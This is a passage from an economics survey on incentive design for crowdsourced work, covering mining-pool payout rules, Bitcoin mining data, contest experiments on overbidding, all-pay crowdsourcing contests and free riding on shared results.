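Suppose Ana supplies half of a pool's power but has been unlucky, so when she finds a solution, only two of the round's ten shares, including that one, are hers. Reporting it now would bring her 20. If she waits for one more share, she has an even chance of finding it herself, and her expected payment rises to 22.7. Waiting also delays the pool's start on the next problem by one share, which costs her 1 on average. She therefore earns more by waiting, and the rest of the pool spends that time on a problem she has already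 solved.

Pay-per-share passes the test because a member's pay does not depend on when the round ends, but the operator can lose an unlimited amount in a long round. Schrijvers and colleagues designed a rule that also passes but does not put the operator at risk. Each share earns 2, and if the round ends before members have submitted 50 shares, the member who found the solution also receives the rest of the 100. In longer rounds, the pool divides the 100 equally among the shares. On average, about 63 percent of the money goes to shares and the rest goes to the members who find solutions.

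They also prove that pay-per-last-N-shares passes if N is at least the average number of shares per solution, but they consider only a delay of one share. If N is 100 in the example, members report ordinary shares promptly too, as long as each has less than half of the power.

| Rule | Pay per share if a solution takes 20 shares | Pay per share if it takes 120 shares | Operator's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
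| Pay-per-share | 2 | 2 | +60 or −140 |
| Split by round | 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Last 100 shares | 1, including 80 shares from earlier rounds | 1 for the latest 100, nothing for the first 20 | 0 |
| Schrijvers and colleagues' rule | 2, plus 60 for the finder | 0.83 | 0 |

The new rule pays somewhat less steadily than splitting by round. In simulations, a member with a thousandth of the total power needed about 200 rounds to be nearly certain of earning a tenth of a reward, compared with 150 when rewards were split by round. A miner working alone needed about 4,500 rounds to be 99 percent sure of earning anything.

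These results apply to a single pool whose members cannot work elsewhere. Rosenfeld proved that a rule which divides a fixed reward among a round's participants can prevent hopping only if it pays the finder alone. The new rule also pays other members, so those who can work elsewhere could still gain by leaving during long rounds. In *Socially Optimal Mining Pools*, Fisch, Pass and Shelat (2017) consider incentive compatibility among competing pools extremely difficult to achieve, and settle for a rule under which no member gains by leaving to mine alone. Doger and Ulukus compare how well the main rules resist hopping and the withholding of solutions, and find pay-per-last-N-shares the most robust. Hopping cannot hurt a pay-per-share pool, but the operator bears the loss when members withhold solutions.

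### When contributors have a better offer elsewhere

Zheng and colleagues ask how a platform can keep contributors who could earn money elsewhere, for example by mining Bitcoin. In their model, a new batch of paid tasks arrives in each round, and its size varies at random. Each contributor decides how much of their computing capacity to commit and uses the rest elsewhere. The platform cannot observe this choice, only the finished work, which depends partly on luck. Its goals are to get everyone to commit their full capacity and to avoid losing money over the long run, a form of budget balance.

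If a platform with a single contributor earns 100 a round from its customers, and the contributor could earn 50 elsewhere, the platform can pay more than 50 and still cover its costs. If the platform earns 50 and the contributor could earn 80 elsewhere, even paying out everything it earns would leave it 30 short, and it would need a subsidy to keep the contributor.

Zheng and colleagues prove that contributors commit all their capacity under plain pay-per-share if two conditions hold. First, customers must, on average, bring in at least as much work as all the contributors can do at full capacity. Otherwise, the platform has to scale the price down, and each person's pay again depends on how much the others do. Second, the price must be at least as high as what every unit of capacity is worth elsewhere. If a machine's most easily spared hours would earn 1 per unit elsewhere and its busiest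 hours 2, a price of 1.50 attracts only some of its time.

Their alternative, pay-per-share with subsidy, removes the condition about outside earnings. Each contributor receives a base price, plus a subsidy if their output over recent rounds reaches a set fraction of what their full capacity should produce. The platform sets the subsidy to raise average pay per unit to the outside value of the contributor's last unit of capacity, which is the one worth most elsewhere. Committing everything is therefore the best choice. Because bad luck can make a hard-working contributor miss the target, the formula divides the subsidy by the estimated chance of qualifying.

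The platform still needs enough work for every contributor. It also has to know each contributor's capacity and outside earnings. Zheng and colleagues assume that contributors report their earnings truthfully, but contributors have an incentive to overstate them. The contributor with an outside offer of 80 could claim 90 and collect an extra 10 a round.

The subsidy does not solve the funding problem either. Zheng and colleagues prove that the platform's average payout is no more than the total needed to match everyone's outside earnings, but the platform's income can be lower than that total. In their second example, the limit is 80 and the income is 50, so the platform could pay out 1.6 times what it takes in. It can afford the subsidy if good rounds make up for bad ones. If the two examples alternated, it would earn 75 a round on average and need to pay about 65. If every round were like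 the second, it would lose 30 a round until it closed. Whether the platform can keep paying the subsidy therefore still depends on contributors' outside earnings.

Zheng and colleagues also show that plain pay-per-share can make contributions unstable from one round to the next, because someone whose pay is scaled down learns that there was too little work to go around and may commit less next time. They argue that the subsidy prevents this because it depends on past work. But their formula scales down both the subsidy and the base price when work runs short, so contributors might still commit less.

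### Rewards for recruiting others

A requester can also pay contributors for recruiting other people. In 2009, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest to find ten red balloons placed around the United States. The winning team gave half of the reward for a balloon to its finder, a quarter to the person who had recruited the finder, an eighth to that person's recruiter, and so on. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Tree Based Referrals for Crowd Sensing Social Systems* (Kandhway and Kotnis, 2016) studies how such a scheme affects the work people do themselves. In its model, tasks arrive at random, members choose how often to try to claim one, and each attempt subtracts from their payoff.

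When tasks are plentiful, every attempt succeeds, and members work as they would for a set price, whether or not they have recruits. When tasks are scarce, a member may take a task that one of her recruits might have taken. Suppose Ana recruited Ben. She earns half of the reward if she does the task herself, and a quarter, without any effort, if Ben does it. If Ben is her only recruit, Ana makes half as many attempts as he does. If she has two recruits who have none of their own, she makes no attempts. In Kandhway and Kotnis's numerical example, a member with three recruits does nothing, and another idle member starts working when each level receives a third of the amount below it instead of half.

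Nobody works if the direct reward for a task is less than the cost of an attempt. To be sure of clearing the tasks as they arrive, the requester must pay a direct reward greater than S/(S − 1) times that cost, where S is the sum of everyone's effort, counting someone without recruits as 1 and someone who does nothing as 0. For ten people without recruits, the threshold is 10/9, or about 1.11, which is also what a unit of work earns when they share a reward of 100.

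Recruitment rewards raise this threshold for a group of a given size. Three people who have not recruited one another need a reward of more than 1.5 times their cost. If one of them recruited the other two and now does nothing, the direct reward must be more than twice the cost. The direct reward is half of what the requester sets aside for each task, so the full reward must be more than four times the cost.

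Kandhway and Kotnis also simulated randomly grown groups and found that total effort levelled off as membership increased. They suggest that recruiting more people may therefore not bring a proportional increase in work. A shared reward produces the same plateau even without recruitment payments, and those payments lower it by leaving less money for those who do the tasks. In the simulation with halving rewards, large groups approach 7.5 attempts per arriving task, so the requester would lose little if some recruiters stopped working. It would lose more in a race like the balloon hunt, where extra searchers could bring an earlier answer.

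## Do real contributors respond to rewards and costs as the equations predict?

Bitcoin mining is the largest real test of proportional sharing. The reward and the puzzle's difficulty are public, so anyone can estimate how much computing power miners supply and what each unit earns.

Over the long run, mining works like a shared reward because the network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle. *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018) explains that the software does this after every 2,016 blocks (the batches of transactions that miners add to the ledger) so that a block takes ten minutes on average. That makes about 144 blocks a day. Each block earns its finder 3.125 new bitcoin, so miners share about 450 new bitcoin a day, plus fees. If total computing power rose by 10 percent just after a reset, blocks would come faster and miners would collect more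 coins for about 13 days. Then the difficulty would rise by 10 percent and the daily total would fall back to about 450.

Bitcoin's mining difficulty rose by 7.61 percent on 27 November 2026. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that pay per unit of computing power fell by 7.08 percent, about the drop expected when a fixed reward is divided among 7.61 percent more units.

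### How total power follows the reward

Under proportional sharing, total work should grow in line with the reward-cost ratio, R/c. Arnosti and Weinberg (2022), in *Bitcoin*, calculate that on 13 October 2020 miners earned about $11.6 million a day from 144 exahash per second, an exahash being a billion billion guesses. By 2026, one exahash per second earned $33,095 a day (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day*), and the mining difficulty at the time implies a total of about 1,060 exahash per second. The daily reward therefore tripled to about $35 million, while computing power grew more than sevenfold. Better machines can explain the gap because they lower c, but this is a loose test because nobody observes c directly.

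Prat and Walter ran a stricter test. In their model, people buy mining machines only when pay per unit of computing power reaches a threshold. The new machines then raise the difficulty and push pay back down. Whenever pay is at the threshold, total power is proportional to the reward, and the threshold falls steadily as machines improve. Prat and Walter fitted only two numbers, the rate of improvement and the starting threshold, and supplied the daily dollar value of the reward. The model tracked total power closely from October 2014 to March 2017, even when they fitted the two numbers to only the early part of that period. In the published version, Prat and Walter (2021) add that a significant share of the rewards went into equipment and that miners' gains were limited, as one would expect with free entry.

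The fit is poorer over weeks and months, mainly because a mining machine has no other use, so its price is a sunk cost once a miner has bought it. Suppose that 0.60 of the machine owner's cost of 1 per unit pays for the machine and 0.40 for electricity. Ten owners sharing 100 a day do 90 units. If the reward drops to 50, the formula gives 45 units, but the owners already have their machines and need only cover the electricity. An extra unit still brings in 0.50, so everyone keeps running and the total stays at 90. They start switching off only when the reward falls below 40, and they buy more machines only when it rises above 100. Between those two points, total work stays the same until the machines need replacing.

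The halving of April 2024 fits this pattern. The protocol halves the number of new coins per block every 210,000 blocks, and that month the number fell from 6.25 to 3.125. The difficulty, recorded in every block, fell from about 88 trillion just after the halving to about 80 trillion in early July, then passed 90 trillion by the end of that month, when the dollar price of a coin was close to its April level. Halving the reward therefore reduced the network's power by about a tenth for about three months. Miners had also known the date for years and could plan their purchases around it. This is why Prat and Walter's model, in which nobody foresees a halving, fits less well around the July 2016 halving.

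Miners also take time to respond to sudden rises in the reward. Prat and Walter found that when the price of bitcoin jumped by 30 percent or more in a day, pay per unit of computing power rose above the threshold for a while, because miners had to wait for manufacturers to build and deliver machines. Pay then fell because computing power increased, not because the price dropped.

Their main model cannot reproduce a fall in power because it assumes that nobody ever switches a machine off. *Bitcoin Mining and Electricity Consumption* (Dai, Kou and colleagues, 2021) adds a second, lower threshold at which miners retire machines, to account for the large dips of late 2018 and 2021. Another dip began in late 2025. Difficulty fell from a record 155.97 trillion in October 2025 to 124.93 trillion in mid-June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak*, 2026).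 By 7 November it had been below its peak for 374 days, compared with 364 days after the crash of 2011 and 253 days after China banned mining in 2021.

Miners can switch existing machines off and on much faster than they can buy new ones. Pay per unit was 14.2 percent lower in early November 2026 than on 9 October. Difficulty fell 9.13 percent in mid-November, which CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026) attributes to miners switching off hardware as the price slid. It rose 7.61 percent two weeks later. Luck in finding blocks moves these figures by 2 or 3 percent, so most of both changes must come from miners switching machines off and back on.

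Evidence on costs is harder to interpret. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) links part of the 2026 decline in mining power to mining companies that redirected their electricity to AI data centres. One of them, Hut 8, had signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion. A better use for the same electricity raises the opportunity cost of mining, so the decline is consistent with the equations. But bitcoin's price also fell by 17 percent in early 2026, and we can't tell from the decline how much each cause contributed. Prat and Walter treat the price of electricity as constant because it varies so little compared with the price of bitcoin. Differences in electricity costs affect who mines more than they affect monthly changes in total mining power.

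### Small cost advantages and large shares

Arnosti and Weinberg use the share equation to explain why a few large operators own so much of the equipment. The equation implies that a miner's share of total power equals the percentage by which its cost per unit is below the going rate.

On 13 October 2020, miners earned $0.93 per exahash. At that rate, a miner with costs of $0.88 per exahash should have 5.4 percent of the network's computing power, and one with costs of $0.83 should have 10.8 percent. The second miner's costs are only about 6 percent lower, but it should have twice the computing power and four times the profit, because profit equals the reward times the square of the miner's share.

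Arnosti and Weinberg cite estimates from 2017 and 2018 that 8 to 11 large miners held a majority of the world's mining power. If eleven equal miners held half of it, each would have about 4.5 percent and would need costs only 4.5 percent below the reward per unit of power. Their combined profit would be 2.3 percent of the total reward. Miners can thus spend nearly all of the reward on costs even when mining is concentrated, which reconciles Arnosti and Weinberg's view of mining as an oligopoly with Prat and Walter's view that perfect competition is a good approximation.

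Figures for mining pools are easier to find but are a weaker measure of ownership. Four pools accounted for over half of all blocks when Arnosti and Weinberg wrote, but a pool combines the machines of many owners, who may be able to move them elsewhere.

The size of the predicted advantage depends on a miner being able to keep adding machines at the same low cost. A site with cheap electricity has a limited supply of it, and rising costs would hold back the largest miners. Access to better hardware can also keep smaller miners active. In the model of *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, letting miners invest in hardware before they compete either raises the number of active miners or leaves it the same.

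### The same contest in the laboratory

Mining data cannot show whether each contributor does as much work as the equations predict, because nobody can see an individual miner's costs. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenter sets the costs and the prize. In a typical experiment, students in small groups each receive a budget and decide how much of it to spend in a Tullock contest, where each person's chance of winning the prize equals their share of the group's spending. Most experiments repeat the contest many times.

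Sheremeta (2013) surveyed 30 contest experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72 percent. In some experiments, the average participant lost money.

The excess grows with the size of the group. In an experiment by Lim and co-authors, which Sheremeta describes, it was 30 percent with two contestants, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. Scaled to a prize of 100, those results are:

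| Contestants | Predicted spending each | Actual spending each | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 32.5 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 30 | 75 | 121 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 33 | 89 | 293 |

The equations predict that each person in a larger group will spend less than half as much as a person in a pair, but people in both spent about the same. The nine contestants together spent almost three times what they could win, which no group can keep doing with its own money.

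Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the 30 studies and found that each extra contestant adds about 20 percentage points to the excess. The excess was also about 45 points higher when people played only once than when they played repeatedly against changing opponents, which suggests that experience reduces it. This second result is less secure because two earlier analyses of the same data found no clear effect of repetition, and the reanalysis rests on 39 averages, only seven of them from one-shot games.

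### Why people spend too much

One explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta asked contestants to bid for a prize of zero, and more than 40 percent spent money. Those who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to bid more when the prize was real. Equilibrium spending is proportional to the total value of winning, so if winning is worth an extra amount w to each person, an excess of 72 percent requires w to be 72 percent of the prize. But a fixed w would produce the same percentage excess in a pair as in a group of nine, and the actual excess is far larger in the group of nine. Some participants may also have bid for the worthless prize only because the experimenter asked them to.

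Mistakes explain the effect of group size better. A confused person who picks a number at random will spend half of the budget on average, and the larger the group, the further that is above the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta tested this with four contestants and a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium is 22.5 each. People spent 29.3 on average with a budget of 60 and 21.0 with a budget of 40. The two studies in the survey without significant overspending both had tight spending limits. However, a larger budget also makes people richer, which may itself lead them to spend more.

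Mistakes also reduce average earnings only slightly. If three rivals each spend 18.75 on a prize of 100, a fourth contestant who spends 25 keeps 5.77 on average, compared with 6.25 for spending 18.75. Such a small loss is hard to notice when each round ends in winning either the whole prize or nothing. In a two-person contest, wrong guesses about the rival can't explain spending above 25, because the best reply to any amount the rival might spend is never more than that.

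Some people also want to finish ahead of the others, and spending more helps because it reduces everyone else's chance of winning. In an experiment by Mago and co-authors, 67 percent of participants behaved as if they cared about their relative standing. People may also overrate small chances of winning. This would raise spending in large groups, but by itself it would make two contestants spend too little.

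Experiments disagree about whether a project can reduce overspending by dividing its reward among contributors instead of awarding it by lottery. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy found that spending was closer to the equilibrium when people divided the prize, and closer still when each extra unit cost more than the last. When the prize is divided, people see what their spending earns in every round, so they can learn. Other experiments have found the opposite ranking, including *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025), in which 222 people formed teams of three and each team played 20 rounds against another. The equilibrium was 250 tokens per team, but teams spent an average of 1,371 in the lottery and 1,466 when they divided the prize. The difference came mostly from the first five rounds, and spending fell over time but remained well above 250. Teams usually overspend more than individuals,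 perhaps out of loyalty to their members, so these figures probably exaggerate what separate contributors would do.

How organisers describe a contest also affects how people behave in it. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, replaced the usual laboratory description with an ordinary raffle in which people buy tickets. First-round spending was significantly lower, and people moved faster towards their best replies. The result held on two continents.

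### What a requester can rely on

Theory predicts the direction of change correctly far more often than the amount. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that total spending rises with the prize and with the number of contestants, as predicted, and that weaker contestants spend less when they face stronger ones. Spending also falls when luck matters more. A requester can therefore rely on the equations more for choosing between two rewards than for forecasting how many units a single reward will buy.

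Experienced contributors probably spend less of their own money than subjects spend in laboratory experiments. Price and Sheremeta found that people spend less when they have earned their budget than when the experimenter gives it to them. Miners whose costs exceed their income for long enough must also leave, whereas a student who overspends in an experiment comes back for the next round. Contributors to a new project may at first behave more like laboratory subjects if they are inexperienced and the stakes are small.

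People who face the same costs and rewards do not contribute equally. In the experiment Sheremeta uses to illustrate the typical pattern, everyone had the same costs and the same prize, yet almost 80 percent spent more than the equilibrium amount, and spending varied widely between individuals. People who dislike risk or losses tend to spend less. A few contributors can therefore do much of the work at a loss without this being visible in average spending, and a project that depends on them may lose a lot of its capacity when they stop.

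Contributors who can talk to each other may do much less work than the equations predict. Cason and co-authors found that two contestants who could communicate usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Ana and Ben, who would both be better off doing 10 units each than 25 each, could make a similar deal, and the requester would then pay 100 for only 20 units of work.

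## What happens when only the best entries are paid?

Many crowdsourcing contests give the whole reward to the best entry. Economists call this an all-pay contest, because every entrant puts in the effort but only one collects the prize. In mining, by contrast, a small miner sometimes beats a large one by luck.

Suppose the requester in the running example gives 100 a day to whichever of ten contributors does the most work. A unit still costs 1, and contributors can rent extra machines to do more than 48 units. No fixed amount of work is stable under this rule. If all ten do 9 units and the requester breaks ties at random, each keeps 1 on average. Anyone who does 10 units wins for certain and keeps 90. The others would respond with 11, then 12, until the winning amount came close to 100 and the losers were better off stopping. The remaining contributor could then win with a single unit, and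 the others would start competing again.

In equilibrium, contributors keep their rivals guessing by choosing their work at random. Let G(x) be the chance that any one of them does less than x units. A contributor who does x wins if all n − 1 others do less, so the average profit is

R · G(x)ⁿ⁻¹ − c·x.

A person randomises between amounts only if they all bring the same average profit. An amount close to zero costs almost nothing and almost never wins, so that profit must be zero. This gives

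G(x) = (c·x/R)^(1/(n−1))

for any amount between 0 and R/c. With ten contributors, someone who does 50 units has a 93 percent chance of beating any one rival and a 50 percent chance of beating all nine. The average winnings of 50 equal the cost.

Since everyone breaks even on average, the group's costs equal the reward, and total work averages R/c, or 100 units. Each person averages 10 units but rarely does anything close to that. Half the time a contributor does less than 0.2 units, and about 7 percent of the time more than 50. The chance that all n entries are below x is G(x)ⁿ, and averaging over this distribution gives the expected best entry:

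(R/c) · n/(2n − 1).

With ten contributors, that is about 53 units.

| Contributors | Total work, proportional sharing | Average total work, best entry wins | Work each, proportional sharing | Average best entry, best entry wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 67 |
| 5 | 80 | 100 | 16 | 56 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 9 | 53 |
| 20 | 95 | 100 | 4.75 | 51 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 50 |

The best entry is largest with two contributors, because each extra rival makes a large entry less likely to win. A lone contributor would do almost nothing. Some theorists have therefore recommended admitting exactly two contributors, as Boudreau and colleagues note in their study of software contests.

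In most of the laboratory experiments that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014) review in *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, contestants who knew one another's costs or values spent more than the equilibrium amount in the early rounds and cut back with experience.

### One good answer or a lot of work

A requester who needs one good answer, such as a logo or an algorithm, can use only the best entry. Paying 100 to the winner buys an entry with 53 units of work on average, while sharing 100 among ten people buys ten entries of 9 units each. The losing entries in the contest take another 47 units of work on average, which the requester can't use.

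A requester who can use everyone's work, as in most computing projects, has much less to gain from paying only the best entries. Average total work rises only from a steady 90 units a day under proportional sharing to 100, with a standard deviation of about 65. Contributors' average profit falls from 1 a day to nothing, so people who can earn even a little elsewhere have reason to leave. Proportional sharing or a set price suits this requester better.

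In *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) measure how much a contest wastes when contestants differ in skill and each knows only their own. They compare it with an auction for a contract, in which bidders promise a level of quality and only the winner does the work. On average, the auction's winner delivers as much quality as all the contest's entries combined. Chawla and colleagues prove that the best entry accounts for at least half of that total, so a requester loses at most half of what the auction would have brought by running a contest instead. In the running example, ten bidders would bid each other up to 100 units, compared with 53 in the contest. However, an auction works only if the requester can hold the winner to the promise, while a contest pays for finished work.

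Requesters can improve a contest by refusing to pay for poor entries. Netflix offered a million dollars for a film-recommendation algorithm that beat its own by 10 percent. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a prize of 100, and each produces between 0 and 1 units of quality for each 1 spent, with every value equally likely. Without a minimum, the best entry averages 25 units of quality and the two entries total 33 on average. If the requester rejects anything below 25, the best entry averages 33 and the total averages 42. The minimum keeps out less skilled contestants and gives the others a standard to reach even if their rival is weak. But a quarter of the time neither Ana nor Ben enters, and the requester gets no entries but keeps its 100.

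Choosing the right minimum requires knowing how skill varies among contestants. Chawla and colleagues show that a contest with a well-chosen minimum delivers at least half of what the best possible auction would for a large class of skill distributions, and at least a quarter for others.

They also prove that no fixed division of the reward produces a better top entry than a single prize. TopCoder, for example, has given two thirds of the reward to the best submission and one third to the runner-up. With the ten identical contributors, this split would leave total work at 100 on average but cut the best entry from 53 units to 44. Contributors would have less reason to aim for first place, because second place would also pay.

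Archak and Sundararajan (2009), in *Optimal Design of Crowdsourcing Contests*, reach the same conclusion for a requester who wants several good submissions. If contestants are risk neutral, the whole budget should go to the top prize. If they dislike risk enough, the requester may do best to offer more prizes than the number of submissions it wants, since people who would turn down a one-in-ten chance of 100 may accept better odds of a smaller sum. Chawla and colleagues also note that earlier proofs of a single prize's advantage for total quality do not generally hold when extra effort brings diminishing gains in quality.

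The number of prizes may matter less in practice than in theory. Kireyev (2020), in *Prize Allocation and Entry in Ideation Contests*, fitted a model to idea contests and simulated changes to their rules. Offering several prizes discouraged stronger participants and encouraged weaker ones, but hardly affected the outcome of contests that attracted many submissions. A larger prize improved the total quality of ideas and the best idea, even where it brought in few extra people. Limiting submissions attracted more entrants but produced worse ideas.

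### When people can stay out

The equilibrium above assumes that the least serious entry takes no effort. In most contests, though, a contributor must at least read and understand the problem. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) adds this effort as a fixed cost, F, to a model in which identical people decide whether to enter and how good an entry to make.

Each person enters with some probability p, and those who enter choose their quality at random. Someone who submits the poorest possible entry wins a single prize only if nobody else enters, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium, that slim chance just covers the fixed cost:

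R · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = F.

If ten people could enter, the prize is 100 and the fixed cost is 10, each person enters with a probability of 23 percent. On average 2.3 people enter, and about one contest in thirteen attracts nobody. Tripling the prize to 300 raises the average only to 3.1. When the pool of potential contributors is large, the average number of entrants is close to the natural logarithm of the prize divided by the fixed cost, so doubling the prize adds about 0.7 entrants. Under proportional sharing, the number of contributors grows faster, with the square root of the reward.

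Everyone enters only if the prize for last place at least covers the fixed cost of entering. A requester could therefore attract more people by paying every entrant something. But Ghosh and McAfee show that moving money from the winner to lower ranks lowers the expected quality of the best entry, even if more people enter, and that charging a small entry fee that goes to the winner raises it. Both results hold provided that each extra step in quality does not raise the cost by a growing percentage, as when every unit of quality costs the same.

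Their model gives the following results for the ten contributors if the requester adjusts the prize to keep its average spending at 92:

| Rule | Prize | Average number of entrants | Chance that nobody enters | Average best entry | Average total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each entrant 5 | 83 | 2.7 | 4% | 39 | 65 |
| No payment or fee | 100 | 2.3 | 8% | 43 | 70 |
| Charge each entrant 5 | 114 | 2.0 | 10% | 46 | 72 |

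Contributors break even on average, so the 92 has to cover both their work and their fixed costs. The fee keeps some people out, which saves fixed costs and leaves more of the money to pay for work. It also makes the prize larger, so those who enter try harder, but it raises the risk that nobody enters. The model leaves out risk aversion, which would probably make a fee less effective.

A requester who wants high total quality rather than one excellent entry may need to pay people to enter instead of charging them a fee. Ghosh and McAfee find that a small fee still helps if each unit of quality takes the same effort. If the effort required rises exponentially with quality, a fee helps when the budget is small, but paying people to enter is better when the budget is large. Improving any one entry then gets much harder, so a large budget adds more quality by attracting more people than by getting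 more effort from each person.

These results apply to rewards that the requester can move freely between ranks. On a question-and-answer site, contributors often write for attention, and the site cannot move that attention from the second answer to the first. Ghosh and McAfee find that such a site should display every answer except the worst, if a minimal answer takes little effort. Hiding more answers would make poor work less rewarding, but it would also reduce the reward for taking part, and the loss would outweigh the gain.

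Many of these sites give points to everyone who answers and extra points to the best answer. *Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2012) shows that a site can choose the two amounts so that selfish contributors behave exactly as its owner wants, provided the quality of an answer depends only on expertise. If quality also depends on effort, no choice of points achieves this when the site ranks answers perfectly, but it can be possible when the ranking is somewhat imperfect.

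### Choosing among many contests

Contributors on a large site can choose from hundreds of contests. In *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions*, DiPalantino and Vojnovic (2009) model users who know their own skill, pick one of many contests with different rewards, and compete for a single prize. A larger reward attracts more rivals, which lowers everyone's chance of winning. They find that participation rises with the logarithm of the reward, whether the contests need similar or unrelated skills. For example, if raising a prize from 100 to 200 brought in five more people, it would have to rise to 400 to bring in another five.

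They compared these predictions with data from Taskcn, a Chinese site where people post tasks such as translation, programming and logo design. The model fitted the data better for more experienced users, who presumably had learned which contests were worth entering.

It is hard to tell from past data on a site like Taskcn what a larger reward does, because requesters tend to offer more for harder tasks. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated the difficulty of 157 Taskcn tasks and found that the better-paid ones required more skill. To separate the effect of reward from that of difficulty, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment on Taskcn in June 2009. They posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks of similar difficulty, and randomly set the reward for each at 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44). Student raters who did not know the purpose of the study scored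 the entries.

Tripling the reward raised the average number of translations from 27 to 35 per task. Most of these were machine translations, which the raters scored far lower than the others. The number of valid translations rose from 4 to 6, and valid programming solutions rose from 3 to 5. These increases are broadly in line with the small response that the theories of entry predict. Liu and colleagues' own model, which leaves out the choice between tasks, predicted no change in participation unless the task had a minimum quality.

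The higher reward improved the average valid translation by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The best translation improved by a similar amount, but the evidence for that is weaker, and programming solutions showed no clear improvement. Liu and colleagues found no difference between the same person's entries in the 100-yuan and 300-yuan tasks. The higher reward had attracted better translators without making any of them work better. Some of a requester's gain from a larger prize may therefore come from drawing better translators away from other requesters on the same site, and it would shrink if all requesters raised their prizes.

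For 80 of the translation tasks, Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of a strong early entry by posing as a user and submitting a good translation soon after the task opened. Contributors on Taskcn could usually see earlier submissions unless the submitters had protected them with a password. One might expect a strong early entry to work like Netflix's minimum standard, keeping out weak contributors and pushing strong ones to do better.

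It had the opposite effect. After controlling for difficulty and posting date, tasks with an early strong entry received 1.3 fewer valid translations, and those scored 0.6 points lower on average. The best of them scored 0.5 points lower. Experienced users tended to avoid these tasks, while people who pasted in machine translations kept coming. The early poster's record of past wins made no significant difference.

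The planted translations were about as good as the eventual winners, so a requester who received one would still have a good solution but would lose much of the chance of getting a better one. Liu and colleagues suggest hiding submissions and contributors' experience until the contest closes. Experienced users already seemed to delay on purpose, submitting valid translations about 0.7 days later than newcomers did.

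### How many rivals to admit

The calculations so far assume that quality depends only on skill and effort, but many problems also involve luck, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Suppose effort made no difference and each entry's quality were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best of two entries would average 67, the same as in the all-pay contest with two identical contributors. With ten entrants, the average would rise to 91, whereas in the all-pay contest it falls to 53.

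Real contests lie somewhere between these extremes. Boudreau and colleagues, who found that extra rivals help with uncertain problems but not with well-understood ones, studied TopCoder's algorithm contests. In each event, TopCoder divided the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems and competed mainly against others in their room. Room sizes varied, partly because some people who registered did not turn up. The researchers could therefore compare results on the same problem across rooms, while allowing for differences in skill.

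Each extra rival lowered a room's average score, typically 283, by about 5 points, so going from 15 people to 20 would lower it by about 9 percent. Scores fell throughout the range, and higher scores fell by more points. But the top score in each room held up better than the rest, because each extra person was also another chance of an outstanding solution.

Boudreau and colleagues found that extra rivals discouraged effort less on more uncertain problems. They measured a problem's uncertainty by counting how many of 16 fields, such as geometry or graph theory, it drew on. Problems from a single field usually had a standard solution. One asked how many overlapping playing cards would make a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of submissions were correct. A problem about basketball tactics combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the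 338 people who opened it solved it.

Because 99 percent of the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, this evidence cannot show whether two contestants would have done better than fifteen on the simpler problems. Only about a third of the algorithm contests offered cash, and contestants also cared about their ratings, which employers such as Google and Facebook used in hiring. TopCoder's managers saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash, so a requester whose contest does not help contestants build a reputation cannot count on the same effort.

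Later theory is more favourable to open entry than the advice to admit only two. Korpeoglu (2015) finds that open entry is best more often than earlier models implied, because a larger field also raises the standard that a winner has to beat. *Parallel Innovation Contests* models people who can enter several contests at once and divide their effort between them. Organisers gain from allowing this when solution quality is uncertain enough, because each contest then draws on more people's attempts.

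## What if contributors want the shared result itself?

Contributors sometimes want a project's result as well as, or instead of, money. For example, several hospitals might train a diagnostic model together because each will use it. As the others contribute more data, each hospital gets a better model but has less reason to collect its own data.

Suppose ten people pool data to train one model. A model trained on m samples is worth 100 − 100/m to each of them, so each additional sample adds less value than the one before. Each sample costs 0.01 to collect. Someone working alone would stop at 100 samples, because the 101st would add slightly less than 0.01. The model would be worth 99 to them, or 98 after costs.

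When ten people share the model, they still collect only 100 samples in total. One more sample would add 0.0099 to each person's value, or 0.099 across the group, but the person collecting it would pay more than their own 0.0099 gain. The group would do best to collect about 316 samples, the point at which another sample adds only 0.001 for each person. With equal costs, any division of the 100 samples is an equilibrium. For example, one person might collect all of them and be left with 98 after costs, while the nine free riders each get 99.

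### Why one person can end up doing everything

Contributors usually differ in how much they value the result and in what their work costs them. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the person with the highest ratio of value to cost then does all the work. Each person has a target total, beyond which another unit of work is not worth its cost to them. The person with the highest ratio has the highest target, and once they reach it, nobody else has a reason to add anything.

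If Ana can collect samples for 0.0064 each, her target is 125, while everyone else's is 100. She collects all 125, and the other nine collect none. She keeps 98.4 and they each keep 99.2, so she ends up worse off than they do even though her cost is the lowest.

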